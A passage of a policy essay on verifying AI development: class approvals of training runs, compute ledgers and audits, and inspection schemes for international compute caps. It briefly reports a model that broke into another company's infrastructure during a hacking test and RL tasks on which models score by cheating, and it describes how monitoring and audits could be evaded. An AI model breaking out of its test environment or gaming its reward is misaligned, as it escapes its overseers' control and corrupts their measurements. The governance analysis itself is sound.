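| Classes, exceptions, spot checks and large runs | 29,200 | 16 |
| Launches only | 8,000 | 4 |

Sixteen reviewers is a manageable number for a company that spends billions of dollars a quarter on compute. Six embedded evaluators, with 10,800 hours a year between them, could not do all the work, but they could review every large run and a third of the classes. The class system also works fairly well as the number of runs grows. If AI agents increased the number of runs tenfold, to ten million, without creating new classes, the reviews would take 119,200 hours, or 66 people, which is about four times as many reviewers.

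The number of classes is the weak point. If engineers changed the tools or the isolation so often that the developer needed 2,000 approvals a year instead of 200, those reviews alone would take 160,000 hours. The developer would then be tempted to define classes more broadly, but approving a class that ranged from spelling tests to hacking attempts would provide little protection.

A class approval can also spread one mistake across thousands of runs, because they all depend on the same assumptions. If one assumption fails, the approval has to lapse for the whole class. OpenAI did something like this in September, when it paused training, testing and tool use for all its most capable models because of a gap in the controls around one run. A developer that wants shorter pauses has a reason to define its classes narrowly and run them on separate infrastructure.

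Monitoring also takes compute and staff time. OpenAI put the overhead in August at roughly 20% of the compute that the monitored models use to produce output. If a developer's research models used 200,000 chips to produce output, monitoring them would need about 40,000 more. OpenAI's most urgent alerts also page its safety, security and research teams. Keeping one person from each team on call at all hours takes 3 × 8,760 = 26,280 hours a year, or almost 15 people's full-time work, although they can do other things while no alert is active.

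### The case for checking at launch

Given these numbers, a drafter could reasonably keep launch as the main checkpoint. Four reviewers could handle the launch reviews in the example, and the launch date is easy to identify. Safety staff are already under pressure. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* quotes a memo in which Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that the company was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that demands on safety were growing. If a new rule makes safety staff review experiments, they may do worse work on the models that millions of people use.

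Exposure also increases most sharply at launch. Many more people use the model, in many more situations, and some deliberately try to make it cause harm, whereas research staff are fewer and known to the company. On current evidence, this is a sound argument for checking for misuse risks before release. It doesn't address harm that a model causes while still in research, and in July, tests run by a small group of researchers were enough to cause a break-in at another company.

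Another advantage is that testers have a finished model. A result from halfway through training may be out of date within a week, and an early version may do badly on a safety test because its safety training comes later. But testing the finished product can give a misleading picture of how the same model behaves when researchers use it. After the July incident, OpenAI measured how often a model would break into infrastructure during the same hacking test. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT users get. A pre-release check would have tested the model in that safer setup, which was not the one researchers had been using.

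Developers can do both kinds of check. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of three companies' policies, found that they typically provided for tests during training as well as before and after deployment. This helped in the case of Astra, for example, where internal evaluations of a model on its way to release gave OpenAI a reason to tighten security around the model's development months before a final launch check would have been possible.

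A launch check relies on tests run beforehand. OpenAI uses evaluations like the ones in July to decide what safeguards a model needs before deployment, and it runs them with fewer safeguards than its public products have so that it can see what the model can do. A law that demands more evidence at launch will therefore lead developers to run more of these tests. Each class of test needs its own approval before it starts, even if the developer only has to show the results to a regulator at launch.

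## Auditing all of a developer's compute

Approving runs in classes covers only the runs that the developer lists, so no reviewer looks at a run started outside the list. A compute ledger is a record that assigns all of a developer's chip-hours to identified workloads, such as a training run, a service for customers or a set of experiments. The entries have to add up to the number of chips multiplied by the hours in the period, so a missing run would show up as a gap. The ledger also doesn't require anyone to decide where one run ends and the next begins.

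A ledger also covers experiments and unreleased models, which rules about released models don't cover. These account for much of the R&D spending that Denain and Wu found outside final training runs.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) probably has the most detailed plan for such a ledger. It proposes slowing AI development by capping the share of compute that goes into making models more capable, which requires a measure of that share that outsiders can trust. In the version on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay runaway self-improvement by a year. Drafters who aren't interested in a cap could still use the ledger to check that a developer's list of runs is complete.

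### From the log to the audit

The first step is a database that covers every GPU-hour the company uses. An R&D entry gives the job's owner, the type of chip, the time window, and the code and datasets. For inference, which means using a trained model to produce output, the entry gives the account, the model, the number of tokens and usually the transcript. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, one entry is a training job of 96,000 GPU-hours and another is a customer's session of 0.4 GPU-hours.

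Entries also link to one another. An R&D job's entry links to the agent that started it and to any jobs or agents it started, while a monitoring job's entry links to the workloads it watches. These links matter more as agents take over experiments, because an auditor can trace a training job back through several agents to the person who set them to work. The links can also expose a wrong label. For example, if an agent that the company logged as safety research starts 300 pretraining experiments, the auditor can follow the links from that agent to all of them.

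Next, the company converts its different chips to a common unit:

H100-hours = Σ (chip-hours × weight of that chip)

It then uses both AI and people to sort the workloads into those that advance capabilities and those that don't. Dean and Larsen put any work that improves what models can do in the first group, even if it also makes them safer. This includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating training data, training better models, and the internal inference that supports all of this.

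The company also estimates idle compute, such as spare machines, downtime and new racks that haven't started work. This estimate needs checking because a company could easily hide a workload by reporting it as idle compute. Power use can help reveal this, since a busy chip draws much more power than an idle one. A rule should also cover chips that wait inside a running job, as many did during Olmo 3's RL.

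The company then publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks. Dean and Larsen's example looks like this:

| Category | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

Adding the 2% to the 64% gives 66% for capabilities. The report would also explain the method, give the chip weights, estimate the error and list discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. Finally, it would describe a random sample of about 30 non-capabilities projects, with each project's chance of selection proportional to its size.

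An outside auditor verifies all this. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first put the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later move it to financial filings or a regulation with real liability. They expect that chief executives and boards would then check the figures carefully to protect themselves. SB 53 alone may not give them enough reason to do so, since its penalties are tiny compared with what these companies spend on compute.

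### Two weeks at an invented company

Suppose a company has 600,000 H100s and 200,000 newer chips that each do twice the work of an H100. Together they equal a million H100s, and in two weeks (336 hours) they provide 336 million H100-hours. The ledger, with small jobs grouped together, might contain these entries:

| Workload | Chip-hours (millions) | Weight | H100-hours (millions) | Share | Company's label |
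|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL for the next model | 50.4 | 2 | 100.8 | 30% | Capabilities |
| 12,000 small experiments | 67.2 | 1 | 67.2 | 20% | Capabilities |
| Researchers' coding agents | 33.6 | 1 | 33.6 | 10% | Capabilities |
| Repairing faulty RL tasks | 16.8 | 1 | 16.8 | 5% | Non-capabilities |
| Study of models' inner workings | 6.7 | 1 | 6.7 | 2% | Non-capabilities |
| Chat app | 16.8 | 2 | 33.6 | 10% | Customers |
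| Business customers | 40.3 | 1 | 40.3 | 12% | Customers |
| Misuse classifiers | 13.4 | 1 | 13.4 | 4% | Safeguards |
| Idle chips | 23.5 | 1 | 23.5 | 7% | Idle |

The company's published figures are 60% of compute for capabilities R&D and 7% for non-capabilities R&D. The auditor then asks about the faulty RL tasks, on which a model could get a high score by cheating. The team is rewriting them to prevent this, which is safety work. But the next model will train on the repaired tasks and will probably learn more from them, so the project advances capabilities under Dean and Larsen's definition.

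Moving that one entry raises the capabilities share only from 60% to 65%, but it cuts the non-capabilities share from 7% to 2%. If the company had advertised safety's share of its R&D compute, that figure would fall from 7 ÷ 67, or 10.4%, to 2 ÷ 67, or 3%. A company could therefore more than triple its advertised safety share by reclassifying a small part of its compute.

The chip weights matter less in this example. If the company wrongly counted each newer chip as a single H100, its original 60% share for capabilities would fall to 56%. The effect would be larger at a company that reserved its newest chips for research and served customers on older ones.

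The random sample would probably catch the faulty label. If a share q of the compute under "non-capabilities" belongs elsewhere, the chance that at least one of 30 draws lands on it is

1 − (1 − q)³⁰

Here q is 5 ÷ 7, so about 21 of the 30 draws would pick the same project. For each report, the chance that at least one draw picks the project is 79% if q is 5%, and 26% if q is 1%. Even then, the auditor may not recognise a wrong label, because the company writes the description, and one like "making RL tasks harder to cheat on" sounds like safety work and does describe safety work.

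### Anthropic's figures for July 2026

Anthropic had published some figures of its own two months before this proposal. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". A United Nations brief on verifying frontier AI (2025) had similarly listed the amount and allocation of compute among the things outsiders could check now or soon, with audits by people as one method.

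Anthropic measured its use of compute from 13 to 20 July 2026. About 6% of its compute for AI R&D went to safety research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. For the R&D that AI itself carried out, the share was about 12%.

Anthropic calls both figures conservative because they leave out work that improves safety and capabilities together, as well as the separate compute that runs its safety classifiers. It also cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the share of compute is a poor measure of the effort that goes into safety. This is fair, since ten researchers reading transcripts may do more for safety than a thousand chips while using very little compute.

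| | Dean and Larsen's proposal | Anthropic's measurement |
|---|---|---|
| The whole that shares refer to | All compute | Compute for AI R&D |
| Work that serves both purposes | Counts as capabilities | Doesn't count as safety |
| Safety classifiers | A separate category | Left out |
| Period | Every two weeks, for example | One week |
| Outside check | Auditor verifies each disclosure | Planned, by several organisations |

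The two sets of categories are more consistent than their percentages make them look. In Dean and Larsen's example, non-capabilities R&D takes 4% of all compute and R&D as a whole takes 68%, so non-capabilities R&D takes 5.9% of R&D compute, almost exactly Anthropic's figure.

One week is a short sample, so a large pretraining run that started or ended that week could have moved the share by several points. A company that chooses which week to report can also choose one that makes it look good. Anthropic expects its numbers to change if companies agree to slow down together. It describes the measurements as prototypes, and IT之家 reports that comparing companies would still need a common method and independent verification.

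Publishing only safety's share of R&D also hides where any extra safety compute came from. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Moving compute from capability research to safety delays new capabilities, while moving it from customers leaves the schedule unchanged but lets the company learn more about safety before those capabilities arrive. In one version of the model, moving compute from customers to safety early on cuts the probability of catastrophe at full speed from 75% to 51%. The size of the effect depends on Gan's assumptions about how much safety research helps, which nobody has measured well.

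Suppose the company in Dean and Larsen's example doubles its safety compute from 4% to 8% of the total. If the extra 4% comes from serving customers, safety's share of R&D compute becomes 8 ÷ 72, or 11.1%. If it comes from capability research, the share becomes 8 ÷ 68, or 11.8%. A reader of Anthropic's figure could hardly tell these cases apart, although only the second slows progress at the frontier. A full ledger gives every category as a share of all compute, so it would clearly show which category had shrunk.

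### Work that serves two purposes

In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) consider counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work, which is the simplest way to end arguments over labels. This rule would be very hard to game, but it would give a company under a cap no room to move its compute into safety research. It would also restrict public access to models, which they value because it spreads power and lets people see what AI can do.

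They therefore exempt narrow safety work and narrow product development, but count doubtful cases as capabilities work, because they would much rather mislabel harmless work than let real capabilities work escape. If the exemptions prove too hard to judge, they would drop some of them. This is a sensible rule for enforcing a cap, but safety methods that also make a model more useful would have to compete with ordinary capability research for the same limited compute, and a company might abandon some of them. A related problem appears in Gan's model, where committing compute to safety in advance has little downside in most of the versions Gan tested, except when safety work also advances capabilities.

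If a drafter wants only transparency, the disclosure could have a separate line for these projects, which serve both purposes. In the invented ledger, the disclosure would list 60% for capabilities, 5% for both and 2% for safety alone, and readers could decide for themselves how to classify the 5%.

Somebody also has to label the entries, and a developer that starts a million runs a year would add about 38,000 every two weeks, not counting customer sessions. AI could do most of the labeling. For another of its September measurements, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 R&D tasks from its work records and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels. Claude researched how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model judged how far AI had taken it over. The same approach could work for a ledger, but the auditor should use its own classifier, because a company's model that learned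 its labels from the company's staff would probably repeat their generous ones. People should also read the largest entries.

### Inference that returns to training

When a customer asks a model for help with a spreadsheet, the compute belongs under "serving customers". If the developer later trains on that conversation, the same compute has also produced training data. Dean and Larsen reclassify such compute under "capabilities", even if the developer paraphrases the conversation before training on it.

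When a conversation takes place, the company may not know whether it will later train on it. If it decides in October to use chats from June, its disclosures for June were wrong, even though everyone was honest. The simplest fix is to let companies correct old reports, as they do with financial accounts. If the invented company later trained on a quarter of its chat app's output, it would have to reclassify 2.5% of its compute as capabilities, raising that share from 65% to 67.5%.

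A developer can also train on the output of a rival's model, as Anthropic says MiniMax did with Claude. The compute used to produce that output would have looked like ordinary customer use in Anthropic's ledger and wouldn't have appeared in MiniMax's, because the model ran on someone else's chips. Auditors can therefore miss such a transfer even when both ledgers are accurate, unless developers also have to report the AI services they buy.

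### Compute outside the ledger

Lifland (2026) explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that an auditor must confirm both that the compute it can see went where the company says and that there is no compute it can't see. The second is harder because some developers mainly rent their chips from several cloud companies, and an affiliate or contractor could rent more.

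Outside estimates are too rough to show whether a developer has hidden some of its compute. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025 is 875,000 H100-equivalents wide, so it could not reveal a hidden cluster of 50,000. Auditors would do better to compare the company's invoices with its suppliers' sales records. This would be much harder in an audit between states, where nobody may be willing to hand over invoices.

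Hidden compute matters most under a strict cap. If a company with a million H100-equivalents truthfully reports that 15% of them work on capabilities, but secretly rents another 50,000 for the same purpose, its real capabilities compute is a third higher than it reports. If it had reported 65% and hidden the same 50,000, the real figure would be less than 8% higher.

Lifland argues that nearly every other way to slow AI development needs this kind of audit too. For example, Amodei proposes a wait before a company can use a new model for AI research. To enforce it, an inspector has to know that none of the company's internal workloads run that model, and that staff aren't using the public version for research through a customer account. Checking compliance with an approval system for training runs also requires the audit, since an unapproved run could be taking place in a data centre that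 nobody has inspected. Lifland has medium confidence in these arguments. They also come from only a few people. Larsen, Lifland and Westover wrote the analysis of loss limits together, so their agreement about ledgers is weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be.

### Private customer data

Some business customers pay for "zero data retention", under which the developer doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers. Dean and Larsen's log therefore stores no transcripts for these accounts, but it still records the account, the chips, the time, the model and the number of tokens.

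A dishonest developer could also use this privacy to hide research. It could open an account for a shell company, promise that account zero retention, and use it to generate training data. An auditor could look for this without reading the output, by checking who owns the account, whether it pays a market price, and whether large amounts of its text flow back to the developer's storage. None of these checks is conclusive, but a fake customer that had to pass all of them would be hard to maintain.

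The developer's secrets also need protection, because an entry that lists code and datasets could help a competitor. In METR's study of Anthropic, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. The auditor of a ledger should have at least these rights. Even then, the public would have to trust the auditor's judgement on many individual labels.

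### The 6% estimate

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a cap would give companies a strong reason to cheat. Two of their biggest worries, the use of outside compute and the mislabelling of capabilities work, can happen without anybody intending to deceive. They therefore want each disclosure to state explicitly that the company is doing neither. They also warn of conspiracies inside a company that its leaders don't know about.

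Larsen and Dean argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6% even under this pressure. The figure rests on their argument about what such measures would achieve, and they say they published quickly and aren't very confident in any single detail. A trial in which one team hid workloads and another tried to find them would give the estimate a much better basis, and a developer could run one fairly cheaply on part of a cluster. For now, a drafter should treat 6% as a design target.

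How accurate an audit with a 6% error would be depends on what the 6% is a percentage of. If it means six points of all compute, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%, which is 40% over the 15% cap. If it means 6% of the reported figure, the true share would be at most 15.9%. Lawmakers would have to specify which they meant, because an error of six points would be minor for a company reporting 65% but serious for one reporting 15%.

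The hidden work could also be large in absolute terms. Six percent of a million H100-equivalents is 60,000 chips. At the 35% utilisation used earlier, those chips could complete six runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, each big enough to make a company a frontier developer under California law.

### Dangerous work in a small entry

Even in a perfect ledger, the amount of compute an activity uses would be a poor measure of how dangerous it is. Westover and Sheffield treat activities that use little compute as negligible, which is reasonable if the aim is to slow AI progress as a whole but would be a mistake in a rule meant to prevent accidents. Suppose the invented company tests a model's hacking ability on 500 H100s for 12 hours, using 6,000 H100-hours, or about 0.002% of the two-week total. If the company correctly labels the test as safety work, and the study of models' inner workings is the only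 other entry in that category, the chance that a sample of 30 projects includes the test is less than 3%.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* expects that checking only totals, such as a model's training FLOP or the split between training and inference, won't be enough. Individual entries are more useful because an inspector with access to the database could search for every workload that used a particular model, however small, and read the transcripts.

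The fields that Dean and Larsen list don't include the tools a model could use or the networks it could reach, so the inspector would have to work those out from code and transcripts. Adding both as fields would take little work and would let software pick out the short test with internet access among thousands of harmless ones. But the developer would have to fill them in and check them before the test starts, because a report every two weeks would come too late to stop an accident like the Hugging Face breach, which took only days.

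## Verifying large training runs between states

An auditor can check a compute ledger only if the company opens its database. A government that suspects a rival state of secret AI work can't expect that access, because job records would reveal the rival's best training methods. It also couldn't rely on the records, because the rival could falsify them. The government's inspectors have to start from things that are harder to hide or fake, such as the chips and the cables between them.

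Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, surveyed verification methods. They assume that a cheating state has physical access to its own chips and may spend billions of dollars on evading the checks. But such a state also wants to appear compliant, which makes it easier to deter. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* points out that a secret project fails if inspectors discover it once, whereas an openly hostile attacker can keep trying. Inspectors therefore don't have to see everything, as long as the chance of discovery and the penalty are together high enough to deter cheating.

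### Snapshots, training records and inspections

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out an early design for such a system. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) It has five steps:

1. Governments build a directory of AI chips. Fewer than two dozen plants could make suitable chips in 2023, so monitors could count the chips as they left each plant and record every later owner.
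2. Software built into each chip pauses it at random moments and copies the part of the model in its memory. It also computes a hash of the copy, a short code that practically no other data would produce. The developer stores the copy, and the chip or a server that the inspectors trust stores the hash. If the moments were predictable, a cheat could swap in a harmless model just beforehand.
3. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, with the code, settings, data in order and regular checkpoints. Inspectors receive only hashes of these.
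4. Inspectors pick chips at random from the directory. They visit each one or have it sent to a neutral site, check its serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes.
5. For each hash, the developer has to produce a transcript that leads to it. A data centre that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside, repeats short stretches of the training and compares the results with the developer's checkpoints. It then tests whether the run kept the agreed rules, and the inspectors learn the answer without seeing the data or the model.

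The last step can take fairly little compute. If a transcript has 1,000 stretches between checkpoints and 5% of them are false, repeating 59 of them chosen at random gives a 95% chance of including a false one and uses about 6% of the run's original compute. With 10,000 shorter stretches, repeating 59 uses only 0.6%, but the developer has to store ten times as many checkpoints, and each may take up terabytes.

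A developer who wanted to cheat would try to forge a harmless-looking transcript that ends at the real snapshot. To make this harder, Shavit would have developers commit to their data and settings before training starts, when nobody knows what the snapshots will contain. Every run would also have to start from random parameters that inspectors can reproduce. This would stop a developer from reporting one long run as many short ones, each starting where the last one ended. It would also hinder honest developers who continue from an old checkpoint, as Ai2 did with Olmo 3.1 Think, unless they could link the new transcript to the old one.

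No secure version of this test existed when Shavit wrote. Researchers had fooled earlier versions with forged records, and Shavit left designing one that a state couldn't fool as an open problem. RL is particularly difficult for this kind of test because the model generates its training data during training, so the developer can't commit to that data in advance.

The test also has to allow for innocent differences. Repeating the same training gives slightly different results because of hardware noise, so the data centre can only check that the results are close. A snapshot from a branch that the developer abandoned won't match the final model's history at all. The K2-Horizon team rolled back its largest model's pretraining 40 times, and would have needed to keep records of the discarded branches to avoid suspicion. *A system overview* recommends that states agree in advance how to investigate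 a mismatch. The agreement will soon collapse if they treat every fault as cheating, but excusing every mismatch as a fault would let a state pass off cheating as an error.

### How many chips to inspect

Suppose a share f of a state's chips took part in a forbidden run, and inspectors pick k chips at random. The chance that they pick at least one of the guilty chips is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If f is 1%, about 298 inspections give a 95% chance. The number of inspections is the same whether the state has 10,000 chips or ten million, although a run on 1% of ten million chips is much larger.

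The share depends on the size of the run:

f = H ÷ (a × T × C)

H is the run's FLOP, a is the FLOP one chip does in a day, T is the length of the run in days, and C is the number of chips the state has. The formula doesn't include the number of runs. A forbidden run on 10,000 of a million chips is equally easy to find whether the other chips are working on ten permitted runs or a million. Splitting it into 100 runs on 100 chips each wouldn't change the chance of finding a chip used for forbidden training, because together the runs would still occupy 1% of the fleet.

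For the fleet of a million H100s used earlier, at 35% utilisation, a 30-day run would require these inspections:

| Size of run (FLOP) | Chips in use | Share of fleet | Inspections for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 111,000 | 11% | 26 |
| 10²⁵ | 11,100 | 1.1% | 270 |
| 10²⁴ | 1,110 | 0.11% | 2,700 |
| 10²³ | 111 | 0.011% | 27,000 |
| 10²² | 11 | 0.0011% | 270,000 |

Finding a training run one-tenth the size takes ten times as much work. A team that could easily check for runs of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to inspect more than a quarter of the fleet to find one of 10²² FLOP.

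Inspectors also need a chip from the prohibited run to hold a snapshot. Shavit assumes each chip stores one every ten days on average, at random times. After 30 days, 95% of the chips in a run would have at least one, so the number of inspections needed rises only from 298 to about 314.

Using fewer chips for longer barely helps a state that cheats. If it used 0.1% of its chips for 300 days instead of 1% for 30 days, and inspectors checked 298 chips every 30 days, they would have ten rounds of checks instead of one. Their overall chance of detecting the run would be 94.9% instead of 95%, though they might detect it months later. Using more chips for less time doesn't help either, because the chips still make the same total number of snapshots.

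If the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP, a snapshot from before the run reached 10²⁵ does not show a violation, since the developer could have stopped there. Shavit's figures therefore apply to runs that reach at least twice the limit. To catch smaller violations, inspectors would have to plan for a lower limit than the one in the agreement and inspect more chips.

Shavit estimated how many inspectors a worldwide verification system would need if it covered ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Those chips would have about five times the combined computing capacity of the five developers in Epoch AI's estimates at the end of 2025. The system would need 232,000 inspections a year to have a 90% chance of finding a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days of its end. If each inspector did 1,000 inspections a year, that would require 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 that the International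 Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. For runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, the same system would need about 2,300 inspectors.

### Runs that escape the sample

Short runs escape detection because they use few chips and leave few snapshots. The hacking test in the invented ledger, for example, used 500 H100s for 12 hours. Only about 25 of those chips would record a snapshot, so inspectors would have to check roughly 123,000 of the million chips for a 95% chance of finding one. Even then, they would learn which model was in memory but not what it did. Chip sampling would therefore be close to useless against an accident like OpenAI's in July.

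Sampling also covers only chips in the directory. Firms sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips before anyone proposed these safeguards, and many older ones lack the necessary security features. Shavit would exempt some chips at first, because there was no reliable way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate models. A small forbidden run could avoid sampling by using exempt chips.

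The number of runs does affect how many transcripts a developer must keep. Inspectors can't tell whether a snapshot came from a huge run or a tiny one until they see the run's transcript, so the developer has to be able to produce one for any run on a sampled chip. A developer that starts a million runs a year would have to keep a million transcripts, even though inspectors might ask for only a few hundred.

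### Other ways to check what chips are doing

Shavit's system needs new software on the chips and a great deal of trust in it. Scher and Thiergart list alternatives, with rough estimates from November 2024 of how feasible each one was and how long it would take to develop:

| Mechanism | Feasibility | Development time | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry of workloads | High | Under 1 year | Contains secrets and may be false |
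| Re-running samples | Medium | 1–5 years | Both sides must trust the data centre |
| Limits on links between groups of chips | High | Under 1 year | Training methods that need little communication |
| Patterns of power and network use | High | Under 2 years | Inspectors must see the code at first |
| Monitoring built into hardware | Medium | 2–5 years | Back doors and tampering |

*Registries and re-running.* A registry is like a compute ledger, but a rival state would keep it encrypted. Inspectors would check samples by re-running them, as in Shavit's last step. This requires a trusted data centre, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order" because the code and parameters that go into it might be among a state's most closely guarded secrets.

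The state would then argue that its verified workloads leave too few chip-hours for a forbidden run. This argument has a gap because chips often repeat operations during training to save memory. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a developer declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP that actually took 1.5 × 10²⁵. If the developer lied about the repetition, it could hide 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of other work.

*Limits on links between chips.* In ordinary large-scale training, groups of chips constantly exchange updates to the model. When a model answers questions in text, the groups have little to exchange. An agreement could therefore let chips communicate quickly within a group of, say, 128, but only slowly with anything outside it. Inspectors could verify this by checking the cables and switches, without seeing any code.

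Suppose each group can send at most 10 megabytes per second. Text takes a few bytes per token, so this would be enough for millions of tokens a second. But an update to a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, would take 28 hours to send, and normal training sends one every few seconds. A cheat would compress the updates and send them less often. If compression made each update 100 times smaller, sending one would take 17 minutes. A cheat who trained for 17 minutes between updates would then work at half speed, if the model learned equally well this way. Scher and Thiergart want verification to slow a forbidden run more than 100-fold, so the case for these limits depends on how badly such compression harms a large model. The limits could also block permitted uses that need more data, such as making videos.

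Engineers have made progress on this since 2024. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments on AI chips in which limits on communication distinguished training from inference. It also describes a 2026 prototype by Amodo that limits the connection of each tray of chips. These results show that the equipment can work, but not that it works against a state, which is harder to show.

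RL may be the hardest case for this approach. Most of the chips in an RL run can be generating answers, which looks much like serving customers, while a smaller number update the model. A state could keep the updating chips inside one fast group, or hide them elsewhere, and use its monitored chips to generate the answers.

*Power and network patterns.* Training and inference draw power and use the network differently, but a state could disguise training by slowing it by, say, 20%. Inspectors would do better if they first watched the state run approved code and recorded the power and network readings. They would then need to see the code again only when the readings changed. Each major software update would require another visit.

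*Monitoring hardware.* A small secure processor could sit beside each AI chip in a case that destroys the chip if someone opens it. The processor could record what the chip does or restrict which other chips it exchanges data with. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test such an add-on in less than two years, and build equally strong security into the chips themselves in perhaps three to five. Each state would have to believe that the other had not hidden a back door in the design.

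Partly for that reason, recent work focuses on the network outside the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) builds on proposals to record a cluster's traffic. *A system overview* explains how this could work between rivals. Simple devices on the cables copy the traffic and send the inspectors only hashes of it. The inspectors later choose random samples, and the inspected state feeds the original data into a sealed testing facility that checks whether an approved program could have produced it. Each side can build its own devices and compare their outputs, so neither has to trust the other's chips.

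Engineers could add these devices to existing data centres. The paper's target is for them to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware they monitor, and ideally 1%. Engineers have built prototypes of the taps, but the design of the full system is still a working draft, and experts have been asked to point out its mistakes. If the system worked, it could identify individual workloads, including short ones that chip sampling would miss.

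States don't have to wait for all of this. Scher and Thiergart stress that access can often replace technology, since an inspector who can enter the building and read the code needs no special hardware. They also expect interviews and whistleblower protections to work well, partly because both have a long record in other agreements. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) argues that research and policy work now would lower the cost of later agreements and ease states' security concerns.

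### Caps in two proposed agreements

All these methods need a rule to verify. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ban on developing AI systems above an agreed amount of compute, but a ban alone doesn't give either side a way to check the other. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, combine a cap with detailed plans for verification. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the race to build AI far more capable than humans. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the full report has more than fifty pages, and the draft agreement has fifteen articles.

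The United States and China would lead the coalition. Scher and colleagues think that a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. The draft sorts training runs by their compute, and some models show what this would mean in practice:

| Training compute | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | A full-size ablation for SmolLM3, about 2 × 10²¹ |
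| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring | SmolLM3's main run, 1.5–3.4 × 10²³ |
| Over 10²⁴ | Banned | DeepSeek-R1, about 4 × 10²⁴ |

A companion text, *Article IV*, also bans post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP. It requires a report containing all the training code and an estimate of the compute before any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP starts. If utilisation was between 5 and 20%, Ai2's extra RL for Olmo 3.1 Think took between 2 × 10²² and 8 × 10²² FLOP, so Ai2 would have had to report it.

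In this middle tier, the coalition would have to approve every run, and a million H100s could complete about a million runs of 10²² FLOP in a year. The number of runs would determine how many people the approvals office needed, though it doesn't affect chip sampling. Class approvals like those described earlier would reduce the work, but by a limited amount, because Scher and colleagues want inspectors to check that each permitted run uses only approved methods.

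Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At 35% utilisation, 16 H100s would take almost six years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴ FLOP. But they would pass the 10²² limit in three weeks and the post-training limit of 10²³ in seven months, so a small group could break both lower limits without owning enough chips to be monitored.

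The draft also restricts research. Scher and colleagues accept that this is normally a bad idea, but they argue that a cap can't hold without it, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. If that continued, danger would extend to ordinary computers, which they don't think governments should monitor. They estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted research, few enough for governments to check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. The research restriction is perhaps the hardest part to verify, since a researcher can have a good idea without using any chips.

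In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 under a different agreement, Plan A. The project presents this as a recommendation, not a forecast. Plan A mainly regulates AI chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that such regulation wouldn't affect phones or laptops, since a single H100 AI chip costs about $40,000. Plan A also requires developers to publish their algorithmic advances, whereas the MIRI draft tries to prevent such advances.

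Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, would accept either agreement. Lifland argues that making AI safe will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Good verification would address part of that objection by letting each side check whether the other had stopped, but it couldn't make either government want to stop.

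### The dispute over cheaper training

Three days after Lifland's post, Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. On LessWrong, backslashN called this "really bad news" for most agreements that rely on verifying compute. Plan A assumes that publishing better algorithms is safe as long as inspectors monitor every cluster large enough to use them. If a frontier model needs less compute than the plan assumes, a smaller, unmonitored cluster might be able to train one.

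Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, concluded more specifically that secret projects are easier than Plan A's designers assumed, and that the pause therefore can't last as long. The disclosure could mean that frontier models need less compute than people believed and that algorithmic advances are easier to find. Plan A would make the second problem worse, because a secret project could read about the advances without running the experiments behind them.

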